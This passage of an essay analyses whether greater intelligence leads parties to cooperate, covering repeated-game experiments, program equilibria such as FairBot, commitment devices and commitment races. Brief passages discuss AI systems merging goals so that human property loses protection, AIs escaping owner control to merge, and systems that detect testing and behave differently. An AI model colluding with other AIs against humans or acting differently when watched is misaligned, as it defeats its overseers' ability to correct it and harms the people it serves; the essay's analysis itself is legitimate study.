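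Permanent cooperation is only one of many equilibria in a game like this. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that some pattern of moves could reach and that give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1 in this game. For example, A might defect in every second round while B always cooperates, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B does best to accept this if A threatens to defect permanently otherwise and δ is above about 0.84, so a determined player may be able to extort the other. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

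Foresight therefore makes good outcomes possible but does not ensure them. If two very intelligent players each expect the other to defect, both will defect, and their expectations will be correct.

### Players who think alike

Some theorists argue that sufficiently similar players should cooperate even in a single round. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed this in 1983 and called it superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains it with a letter that Hofstadter sends to 20 people who can't communicate. In the letter, Hofstadter says he picked them because they think alike about strange problems of this kind. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. Each person therefore gets $38 if everyone replies "C" and $5 if everyone replies "D".

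A participant might reason that the others will probably reach whatever conclusion she reaches. If she chooses "C", she should then expect more of the others to choose it than if she chooses "D". Their reasoning doesn't have to match hers perfectly. She gives up $5 by cooperating and could receive up to $38 from the others, so she expects to gain if she thinks each of them is at least 14 percentage points more likely to choose "C" if she does than if she doesn't.

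The main objection is that her letter has no effect on anyone else's. Whatever the other 19 people have written, she gets $5 more by writing "D". Oesterheld accepts that this is correct if only an action's effects count, but thinks it loses much of its appeal when the other players are exact copies of her in identical surroundings. This is the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory again, and more intelligence wouldn't obviously settle it, since capable people who understand both arguments still disagree. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected.

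Superrationality depends on the participants being alike. Oesterheld explains that the "super" refers to including others and has nothing to do with exceptional reasoning. Two copies of an unintelligent program would be alike enough, even though two highly intelligent strangers might not be. Very able reasoners could also become alike by all accepting the objection, and then they would all defect. Oesterheld expects the idea to matter little between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

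### Test scores and repeated dilemmas

Theory allows both cooperation and defection in most repeated games, so we need experiments to find out which more intelligent people choose. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that universities had run between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, the American university admission test. Jones suggests that smarter groups were following the political scientist Robert Axelrod's advice to be patient and perceptive.

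This evidence is indirect because Jones used each school's average score rather than the players' own scores. Schools with high scores may also differ in wealth, culture or how well the students know one another. Studies that tested the players themselves gave mixed results. In 1974, Terhune found that pairs with higher average scores cooperated slightly more in a game of 150 rounds, but the correlation was only 0.1 and could have been chance. In 1999, Segal and Hershberger had twins play 100 rounds against each other and found a clearer correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated.

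The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that sorted people by ability. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later in groups with similar scores. The students weren't told how the groups had been formed, and almost none guessed. They spent 45 minutes playing repeated games with one anonymous partner after another. The study had 792 participants, including some who were sorted by personality instead and some who weren't sorted at all.

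In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups began by cooperating at similar rates. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones.

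The abler students weren't simply nicer. When Proto and colleagues asked whether people had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel good, the groups gave similar answers. When the researchers lowered the continuation probability to 0.5, both kinds of group cooperated at similarly low rates, except in one high-scoring session.

Cooperation should have been possible in both versions under the formula for permanent punishment, because the threshold with these payoffs is only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But a player also has to judge whether the partner will cooperate. Suppose each partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects, then defects permanently. At a continuation probability of 0.75, trying cooperation earns more than always defecting if at least one partner in six is cooperative. At 0.5, nearly two in five must be. Cooperating in the shorter game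 therefore required much more trust, and a high test score wasn't enough to give players that trust.

Much of the gap between the groups seems to have come from mistakes. Students in the low-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both partners had cooperated, which gained them 2 points at once but put cooperation in later rounds at risk. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people understand a rule, and can even repeat it, but fail to apply it. Small differences in how often players slip add up over repeated rounds. Two players who each slip in 5 per cent of rounds have a 66 per cent chance of getting through four rounds without a slip, compared with 92 per cent if each slips in 1 per cent of rounds. The three economists later studied such mistakes in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022).

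The difference disappeared in games that offered no immediate reward for breaking an agreement. In a repeated Stag Hunt, both kinds of group soon settled on hunting stag and kept doing so. This suggests that ability did not work by making people generally better at coordinating, though the game may have been too easy to reveal such an effect.

### Mixed groups and known scores

Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers. Cooperation increased over time among both. It was about 14 per cent lower in the low-scoring groups than in the mixed ones, while the high-scoring groups didn't cooperate significantly more than the mixed ones. So the lower scorers benefited from being mixed with higher scorers, and didn't reduce cooperation much. The higher scorers reliably answered defection with defection, which may have taught the lower scorers to cooperate. Both halves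 of the mixed groups ended with similar earnings, which suggests that the higher scorers weren't exploiting the lower scorers.

Those players didn't know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues studied what happens when players do know them. Disclosure reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because higher-scoring players had less trust in lower-scoring partners. It also disrupted the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When the two outcomes paid fairly similar amounts, the higher-scoring players tried to force the one they preferred.

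Knowing about ability doesn't always have this effect. In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told people their own scores and the session average, and cooperation looked much the same as in the other sessions. The harm to cooperation may therefore come from learning of a gap with a particular partner. This matters for predictions because participants are unlikely to become more intelligent at the same speed, and the faster ones will probably know they are ahead.

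### Sharing a resource

Players in a two-button Prisoner's Dilemma have little to work out except what the other player will do, but people sharing a resource also have to understand how the resource works. In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* (Baggio, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), groups of four people collected tokens worth two cents each on a computer screen. The tokens grew back faster if the group left more of them uncollected. Each group played six three-minute rounds and could chat before every round. After the third round, the growth rate either halved or doubled without warning.

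Baggio and colleagues measured each group's general intelligence by its members' average university admission score. They measured social intelligence, the ability to work out what other people think and intend, with a test about characters in a short story. On this test they used the lowest score in the group, because they expected that one member who misreads people could spoil the outcome for everybody.

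When the tokens' growth rate fell, groups with both high general and high social intelligence did best. They were less likely to exhaust the tokens, and they collected a larger share of what was available. Groups with high general but low social intelligence ran out sooner, and high social intelligence alone didn't prevent this either. When the growth rate rose, high general intelligence was enough to do well, presumably because group members had less to disagree about.

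The result for exhausting the resource was statistically significant only for groups whose conditions got worse. For the other groups, the best predictor of a round's outcome was the outcome of the previous round. The experiment also compared groups that happened to differ in ability, so they may have differed in other ways too, beyond the trust, amount of chat, sex, ethnicity and religion that Baggio and colleagues controlled for.

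*Social and general intelligence improves collective action in a common pool resource system* (Freeman, Baggio and Coyle, 2020) similarly found that groups high in both social and general intelligence managed the resource better and more consistently, even when the group or the resource changed. More than 500 students at two universities took part over several years, according to Hyatt's *Anthropologist*, an article from Freeman's university. Freeman began by asking whether a community needs nerds or poets, and was surprised to find that it needs both.

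These findings suggest that intelligence doesn't always help when people interact repeatedly. The token collectors could talk and had several rounds to play, without knowing how many. Even so, general intelligence without social intelligence was associated with faster depletion. Baggio and colleagues propose that people with high general intelligence quickly calculate what they can gain for themselves, and are more likely to take it when they are unsure what others will do.

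### Single games and chess players

The obvious prediction is that intelligence makes players defect if they will never meet again. In a 2013 experiment by Kanazawa and Fontaine, more intelligent people did defect more often in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

But other single games give the opposite result. In a study by Burks and colleagues (2009), one person decided how much to transfer to another, who then decided how much to send back. Proto and colleagues point out that people with higher IQ scores made larger first transfers, although a purely selfish second player would keep everything. When they moved second, they returned more to people who had been generous and less to people who hadn't. A large transfer can earn money if enough strangers reciprocate, so these people may have been predicting others well rather than reasoning badly. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous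 moves, by contrast, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate even when certain that the other player will.

The centipede game tests how people reason about a known end. Two players take turns to stop or pass, and the pot grows with each pass. In a common version, the first player can stop at once and take $4, leaving $1 for the other. If the first player passes, the second can stop and take $8, leaving $2. The amounts keep doubling for six moves, and if nobody stops, the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64. The second player moves last and will stop, because stopping pays $128 and passing pays only $64. The first player expects this and will stop one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each move back to the first. Perfect reasoners therefore stop at the first move and get $4 and $1.

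Economists have tested chess players because they are practised at looking ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2009 that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players who had the first move stopped at once, as did every grandmaster. Students seldom stopped at once against each other, but came closer to the predicted result when they played against chess players. However, Levitt, List and Sadoff reported in 2011 that the world-class chess players they tested almost never stopped at once.

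It seems unlikely that one sample of chess players could reason backward and the other couldn't. Levitt and colleagues also gave their players a game that needs backward reasoning but no trust. Two people take turns adding a small number to a running total, and the first to reach 100 wins. If a player may add anything from 1 to 9, whoever brings the total to 90 can be sure of winning, and so can whoever brings it to 80, 70 and so on. Many of the chess players solved this game, and how well they did had no systematic connection with their choices in the centipede game.

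People's beliefs about each other probably explain more. In the $4 version, the first player gains by passing if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the second player will pass too, which would let the first player stop and take $16. A grandmaster who passes may have understood the argument but doubted that the opponent would act on it. The students' behaviour in the earlier study fits this, since they played differently against chess players even though their own reasoning ability hadn't changed. Skill at looking ahead therefore makes a group of people forgo a gain they could share only if they also expect one another to use that skill.

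### From students to more intelligent participants

Intelligence seems to help people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with enough future rounds, and it may hurt in a single round. But it made no difference in the repeated Stag Hunt, it went with more trust in a single transfer game, and one form of it went with faster depletion of a lasting resource. It might be more accurate to say that abler people are quicker to find what pays, given what they expect others to do. That fits both the sorted groups, where keeping an agreement paid, and the single anonymous dilemma, where defecting pays. The depleted commons fits less well, because those groups lost money by using up the resource too quickly. They seem to have understood how the tokens worked better than how the other members of their group would act.

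These findings do not extend far beyond the range of ability that the experiments covered. Most participants were university students, who vary much less in ability than the general population. If the sorted groups differed mainly because some students made fewer slips, the benefit of higher ability ends once nobody makes them. Looking further ahead also adds little beyond the first few rounds when players do not know when the game will end, and it can undo cooperation when they do. Experiments with language models have begun to cover a wider range of ability in the same games, but they have their own difficulties.

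The experiments also ruled out most of what a very intelligent participant might try. A student in the repeated dilemma had two moves, saw exactly what the partner had done, and had the same power to punish as the partner. Nobody could hide a defection, weaken the other side's ability to respond, or invent a new kind of agreement. People can try all of these in real disputes, so the laboratory results are much better evidence about how people keep to a good arrangement than about how they find one or get around it.

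## Agreements between parties who can read and bind each other

The students in those experiments could not inspect a partner's reasoning or sign a contract. Computer programs could in principle do the equivalent of both, because one program can read another's code, and that code determines what the other program will do. The strongest arguments that very advanced parties will cooperate depend on these two abilities.

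### A program that cooperates with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that each player gives a program to a computer, which runs both programs and carries out the moves they select. He used John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

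If both players submit this program, the files match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the files don't match, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is stable, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and no court enforces an agreement.

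The same idea works in other games and with more players. If one player's program differs from the agreed one, all the other programs switch to the moves that hurt that player most. This takes very little intelligence, since comparing two files is easy for a computer. The players only need to submit programs that the others' programs can read, and be bound by what they submit.

Cooperation is fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if somebody adds a comment to one of them, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list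 of other acceptable programs, but would have to judge each of them in advance.

### Cooperation by simulation and by proof

A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs start this way, each waits for the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. If the chance is 1 per cent, two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates, after about 100 steps on average. All the others then copy it. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 in 1 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04.

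Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so a stray comment in an opponent's code makes no difference.

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

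Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone who reads the code can prove that much. By Löb's theorem the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate. This may look like getting something for nothing, but the argument behind it has only a few steps:

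1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Formal arithmetic allows sentences to refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has one. Together with S, this proves that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and do so.
4. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what S states, so we have now proved S.
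5. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

No similar argument leads to defection, because the programs search only for proofs of cooperation.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that two FairBots with a limit on their search still cooperate if the limit is high enough, and that Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this kind of cooperation by computer. More capability therefore helps here until the program can search far enough to find the proof. A program that stops too early defects, and searching beyond the proof adds nothing. The two FairBots can also be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic.

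FairBot's one flaw, according to Barasz and colleagues, is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 5. To correct this, they designed PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Copy-matcher | FairBot | PrudentBot |
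|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matcher | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

### How far binding commitments can go

People can make similar arrangements without computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but fight anyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by changing that choice, even when the divorce itself is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

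Kalai and colleagues define a commitment device as anything that fixes a player's move in response to the other player's commitment. They proved that in any two-player game with a finite number of moves, suitable devices can support in equilibrium any average payoffs that the players could produce together, with a lottery if necessary, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. The folk theorem for repeated games covers the same payoffs, but with commitment devices the players need only one round.

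In one of their games, two rivals each get 2 if both fight. If only one gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, both get nothing. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each gets 5 on average. If each instead randomizes independently, the best equal average is 3.125, and Tennenholtz's programs can't achieve a higher one.

The two players can toss the coin without an outsider. Each submits a secret number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either player picks at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so the other can't rig it. The devices also make the loser give way. Powell thought states lacked this kind of enforcement when they considered drawing lots for an indivisible prize.

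The theorem allows each player to refuse to commit, but it has two demanding conditions. One is that each commitment device must respond to the other device itself, not to the move it produces. Otherwise, commitments can contradict each other. For example, if two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, they cannot both do so.

Even promises that don't contradict each other can fail if they depend only on the players' moves. Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can make binding offers of side payments don't always reach an efficient outcome, even with complete information and free contracts. Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2 for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cancels the gain from defecting. B can do better by instead promising to return anything A pays it and to pay A 1.1 for cooperating. B then defects, because it would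 have to return A's payment for cooperating. A still cooperates, because it gets 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

B ends up with 3.9 instead of 3. Either player can use this trick to secure almost 4, whatever the other promises. But their payoffs never total more than 6, so they can't both get that much, and mutual cooperation can't last. A could have protected itself with a promise that became void if B's promise differed from an agreed text, but A's commitment would have needed access to the text of B's.

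The other demanding condition is that the players have no relevant secrets. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that players who commit after learning their own secrets can reach only outcomes in which no player would gain by acting as if its secret were different. The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for buyers and sellers therefore remains. Players can reach more outcomes if their commitment devices can also disclose secrets on agreed conditions, as in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the source of the 2022 result by Clifton and DiGiovanni mentioned earlier.

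### Merging into one

If two parties find it hard to make and enforce contracts, they might become a single party instead. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considers two companies that could benefit each other. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts without knowing everything about each other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to work for the good of the whole company.

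Dai argues that AI systems could escape that trouble. Two of them could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they own. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it, which he thinks would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one. AIs that can't merge but can change themselves might all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. This process could stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain to verify the change.

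Assadi quotes a stronger claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if somebody sets them against each other. Some people who expect this rely on a particular decision theory, but Assadi points out that readable code and the ability to bind oneself would help under any such theory.

Averaging two parties' goals can produce a successor that serves only one of them. Suppose A wants as many parks as possible, B wants as many libraries as possible, and a library costs twice as much as a park. A successor that values each park and each library equally will build only parks, and one that values a library more than twice as much as a park will build only libraries. To get some of each, A and B have to agree on how to divide the budget or change the form of the goal, so they still have to bargain before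 they merge.

### Deposits, treaty machines and sealed hardware

Less complete binding might be enough for many disputes. One form is a deposit that a party loses if it breaks its word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deposit of 2.5 reduces the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, so it is better to cooperate and get 3. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow, instead of promising to pay penalties later. He thinks the same could work for peace treaties.

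In Assadi's example of a commitment problem, two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of what they dispute. This makes the first country stronger, and it may return with new demands. Suppose its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. If the whole prize is worth 100 and it would lose 10 by fighting, war is now worth 70 to it, while keeping the deal is worth only 60. A deposit of more than 10 would remove the temptation to fight, provided that the country couldn't seize the deposit by winning the war. Cryptographic escrow services that need no trusted bank already exist, although Assadi notes that their main users are now criminals.

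Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement without further orders. Assadi warns about them by pointing to the disarmament contest described earlier, in which a programmer hid a flaw in an inspection program from expert readers. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a similar flaw in the bot.

Existing hardware can partly support such agreements. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip that are meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. These chips can also prove to an outsider which code they are running. But researchers have found ways to extract secrets from them, for instance by timing the chip's operations.

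Schlegel and Sun are most interested in using such chips to forget information. They imagine an American agent who wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, and won't need to pay once it has seen the names. If a program in a sealed chip could inspect the list and then delete it unless the KGB bought it, both sides could safely go ahead. Clifton's plan for revealing a secret weapon needs a similar guarantee.

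### Whether advanced systems can read each other

All this assumes that reading a party's code tells you what it will do. That is true of a ten-line program, but today's AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Two such systems might learn little about how the other will behave from exchanging their code. A sealed chip could prove which network is running, but not how that network will behave.

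Dai's proposal has the same problem. If the parties have to train their joint successor instead of writing it line by line, they can both watch the training and still not know what goals the successor has learned. They could test the successor or run copies of each other in simulated situations, but a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. A program that breaks an agreement may also be hard to punish if it can copy itself somewhere else.

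Very intelligent systems may solve this problem, as is often argued, because they have so much to gain from cooperating. Designers can also try out many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and the ones that can make reliable deals will have an advantage. Assadi, despite his doubts about transparency, allows that the dominant systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read. But a system that only seems reliable has much the same advantage until others discover that it isn't. Greater intelligence would also make the minds being read more complicated, so it isn't obvious that reading them would get easier.

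The objection is weaker than it looks for simple agreements. Tennenholtz's players can be completely opaque because they delegate the decision to a short program that anyone can read. Two inscrutable AI systems could do the same by placing money or equipment under the control of a simple program, provided that the program can detect a breach and neither system can bypass it. A program can hold a deposit and release it on a given date, but it would be much harder for it to detect whether a rival had secretly begun to build a weapon.

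### Choosing the same contract

Even parties who can read each other perfectly have to choose among many possible agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one contract might require both to cooperate, which gives each a payoff of 3. Another might require B to cooperate and let a coin toss decide whether A cooperates or defects, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. Either contract is an equilibrium if both sign it, since each would get only 1 without a deal. But if A submits the contract that favours A and B submits the equal one, the texts don't match and both get 1.

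Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think this is hard to imagine if the two can't talk, but fairly likely if they can. That seems right for a house sale if neither side is stubborn. But if each side binds itself to its own favourite contract before they talk, talking can no longer help them agree. More intelligence doesn't obviously help them choose, because both contracts are efficient and nothing in the game makes one of them correct.

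### When each party would rather stay out

Larger groups have a further difficulty. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if agreement is truly voluntary, each person first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

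Suppose ten towns on a river could build a flood barrier that costs 25 and is worth 10 to each town, whether or not that town pays. The towns that come to a meeting build the barrier if it is worth more to them together than it costs, and they split the cost equally.

- If two towns come, the barrier is worth only 20 to them and they don't build it.
- If three come, each pays 8.33 and gains 1.67. None of them would leave, because the other two wouldn't build.
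- If four come, each pays 6.25 and gains 3.75. Any of them could stay at home instead, let the other three build, and gain 10.

The barrier therefore gets built if exactly three towns come, but every town would rather be one of the seven that stay away. Nobody coming is also an equilibrium, since one town can do nothing alone. If the towns can't arrange who will come, and all are equally likely to, then in the only equilibrium where any of them might come, each comes with a probability of about 9 per cent. The chance that at least three come is then about 6 per cent, although the barrier would gain the towns 75 in total.

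Outcomes in Dixit and Olson's model also range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and Dixit and Olson find that even very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient equilibrium. In the river example, if attending the meeting cost 2, the three towns would each lose 0.33 by going, so nobody would go.

Allowing the builders to exclude others doesn't always solve the problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011), Ellingsen and Paltseva give examples in which some people do better by staying away while others pay to build something, then bargaining for access. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they later found that free contracting always led to efficient outcomes between two players, but could fail with more than two when players were free not to take part.

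Kalai and colleagues' devices offer a way around this, because they extend to more than two players. Each town could sign a contract to pay 2.5 if all ten sign the same text, and nothing otherwise. A town that refused would lose its gain of 7.5 from the barrier, so all ten would do best to sign. But to make this threat, the other nine towns must commit to giving up a barrier that would leave them 65 better off in total, even after paying for it themselves. They have to do this before the tenth town decides, and the tenth might first bind itself to stay out.

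A contract that needs every signature can also easily fail by accident. If each town has a 5 per cent chance of failing to sign by mistake, the chance that all ten sign is only 60 per cent. The towns could lower the requirement to eight signatures, but then some of them could again hope to stay out. More intelligent towns would presumably make fewer mistakes, but they would also notice sooner when their signatures weren't needed.

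### Those outside the agreement

An agreement can be efficient for the parties who make it and bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price wins no business if its rivals automatically do the same. The shops can therefore solve their collective action problem by all charging what a monopolist would, which leaves their customers with higher prices.

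PrudentBot similarly exploits a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot gets a payoff of 3 with FairBot or another PrudentBot, but 5 against the unconditional cooperator, which gets nothing because it cooperates no matter how others treat it.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an essay that takes up Dai's idea of merging, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that humans could live comfortably among much more capable robots, much as retired people live in a foreign country, if the robots used the same laws among themselves as with us. The robots would then have their own reason to keep those laws working. The essay objects that AIs able to merge their goals wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so human property could lose this protection.

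People who keep control of their AI systems may make it harder for those systems to reach agreements, because an owner who can shut an AI down or change its goals can also undo its promises. The essay argues that such an AI probably couldn't merge with one that wasn't under the same kind of control, and might lose out to AIs that could merge freely. The owners could join the agreement themselves, but they would then have to bind their own future decisions, and humans can't prove such a commitment by showing their code.

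## Racing to commit first

The commitments described so far help parties reach agreements that they couldn't have reached on trust. A party can also bind itself to get a larger share. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can believe him when he refuses to pay it. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it for $16,000. (The seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer should pick someone the seller can't easily reach.)

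The buyer needs no skill in argument for this. Schelling denies that intelligence is a general advantage in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A threat of mutual destruction also won't deter an opponent who can't understand it.

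### A game of demands

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and each binds itself to demand either 60 or 40 before seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally. If both demand 60, there is no deal.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken with different numbers. If A thinks B will demand 40 with probability p, A expects

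- from demanding 60: 60p
- from demanding 40: 50p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 10p

Demanding 60 is at least as good as demanding less when p is at least 0.8. In two of the three equilibria, one party demands 60 and the other 40, and nothing is lost. But parties who choose without seeing each other may have no way to tell which should take the smaller share. In the third equilibrium, each demands 60 a fifth of the time, so in 4 per cent of encounters both demand 60 and get nothing.

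The risk grows quickly if the parties can bind themselves to more extreme demands. The table gives the third equilibrium for three versions of the game. In each version, two small demands lead to an equal split.

| Possible demands | Chance that each makes the larger demand | Encounters with no deal | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 or 25 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
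| 90 or 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A demand for 90 brings in more when it succeeds, and a party that asks for only 10 gives up little by taking the risk. In each of these games, both parties know the odds and neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so intelligence alone wouldn't remove the loss.

### The first commitment that the other side can see

If A visibly binds itself to demanding 60 before B makes its demand, B can take 40 or get nothing, so B takes 40. A gets the larger share with no risk of failure. If A could choose any demand, it might ask for 99 and leave B to choose between 1 and nothing.

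Schelling describes a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller each know the worst price the other would accept, whoever makes a firm offer first wins. He then supposes that they must bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer once signed, but the other side doesn't know about it until it arrives. Both may now sign before receiving the other's letter, and if their demands are incompatible, there is no sale.

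The risk of conflicting demands depends on how long letters take compared with how long the sides take to prepare. Suppose each side becomes ready to sign at a random moment in a ten-hour day, and demands 60 unless a letter has already arrived. If letters take an hour, the demands collide whenever both sides become ready within an hour of each other. The chance of this is 19 per cent. If letters take six minutes, the chance is 2 per cent. If letters take an hour but both sides prepare five times faster, so that each is ready at a random moment within two hours, the chance is 75 per cent.

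A party that can't receive messages may have an advantage here, because no news can deter it from committing. Negotiators often bind themselves by making public statements that they would be embarrassed to abandon. Schelling also mentions that if both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can stake its reputation on a demand.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

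Attempts to bind oneself don't always work. A government may announce that it will never compromise, for instance, and then find that the public doesn't mind if it does. The possibility of failure doesn't necessarily make bargaining safer. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises a 2008 result by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which aggressive and incompatible commitment attempts may be unavoidable if parties can try to commit only before they negotiate and those attempts may fail.

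In the 2008 model, an attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability q. Suppose that q is 0.9, and that two uncommitted parties would divide the 100 equally. A expects B to try to commit to taking everything. If B succeeds, A gets nothing whatever A does. If B fails, A gets 100 if A has managed to commit and 50 if it hasn't. On average, A gets

- from trying to take everything: 0.1 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50) = 9.5
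- from not trying: 0.1 × 50 = 5

So A also tries to commit, as long as the attempt costs less than 4.5. The same is true of B, and 81 per cent of the time both succeed and end up in conflict. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability of conflict is q².

If attempts to commit never failed, A would gain nothing by trying when B was sure to commit, and could save itself the effort. One party might then take everything without conflict, though another equilibrium carries a high risk of conflict. A small chance of failure removes the peaceful outcomes, because it gives each party a reason to try even when it expects the other to try. If attempts succeed 99 per cent of the time, the model predicts conflict in 98 per cent of cases.

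Ellingsen and Miettinen derived this by ruling out any strategy that does worse than another no matter what the opponent does, then repeating the step with the strategies that remain. A more intelligent party would presumably be better at this reasoning, and so more likely to end up in the conflict the model predicts.

When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule can affect whether commitments lead to inefficient outcomes. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players may declare before each vote that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some amount, and the declaration binds them with a fixed probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave a stubborn player out.

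### What people did when they could commit

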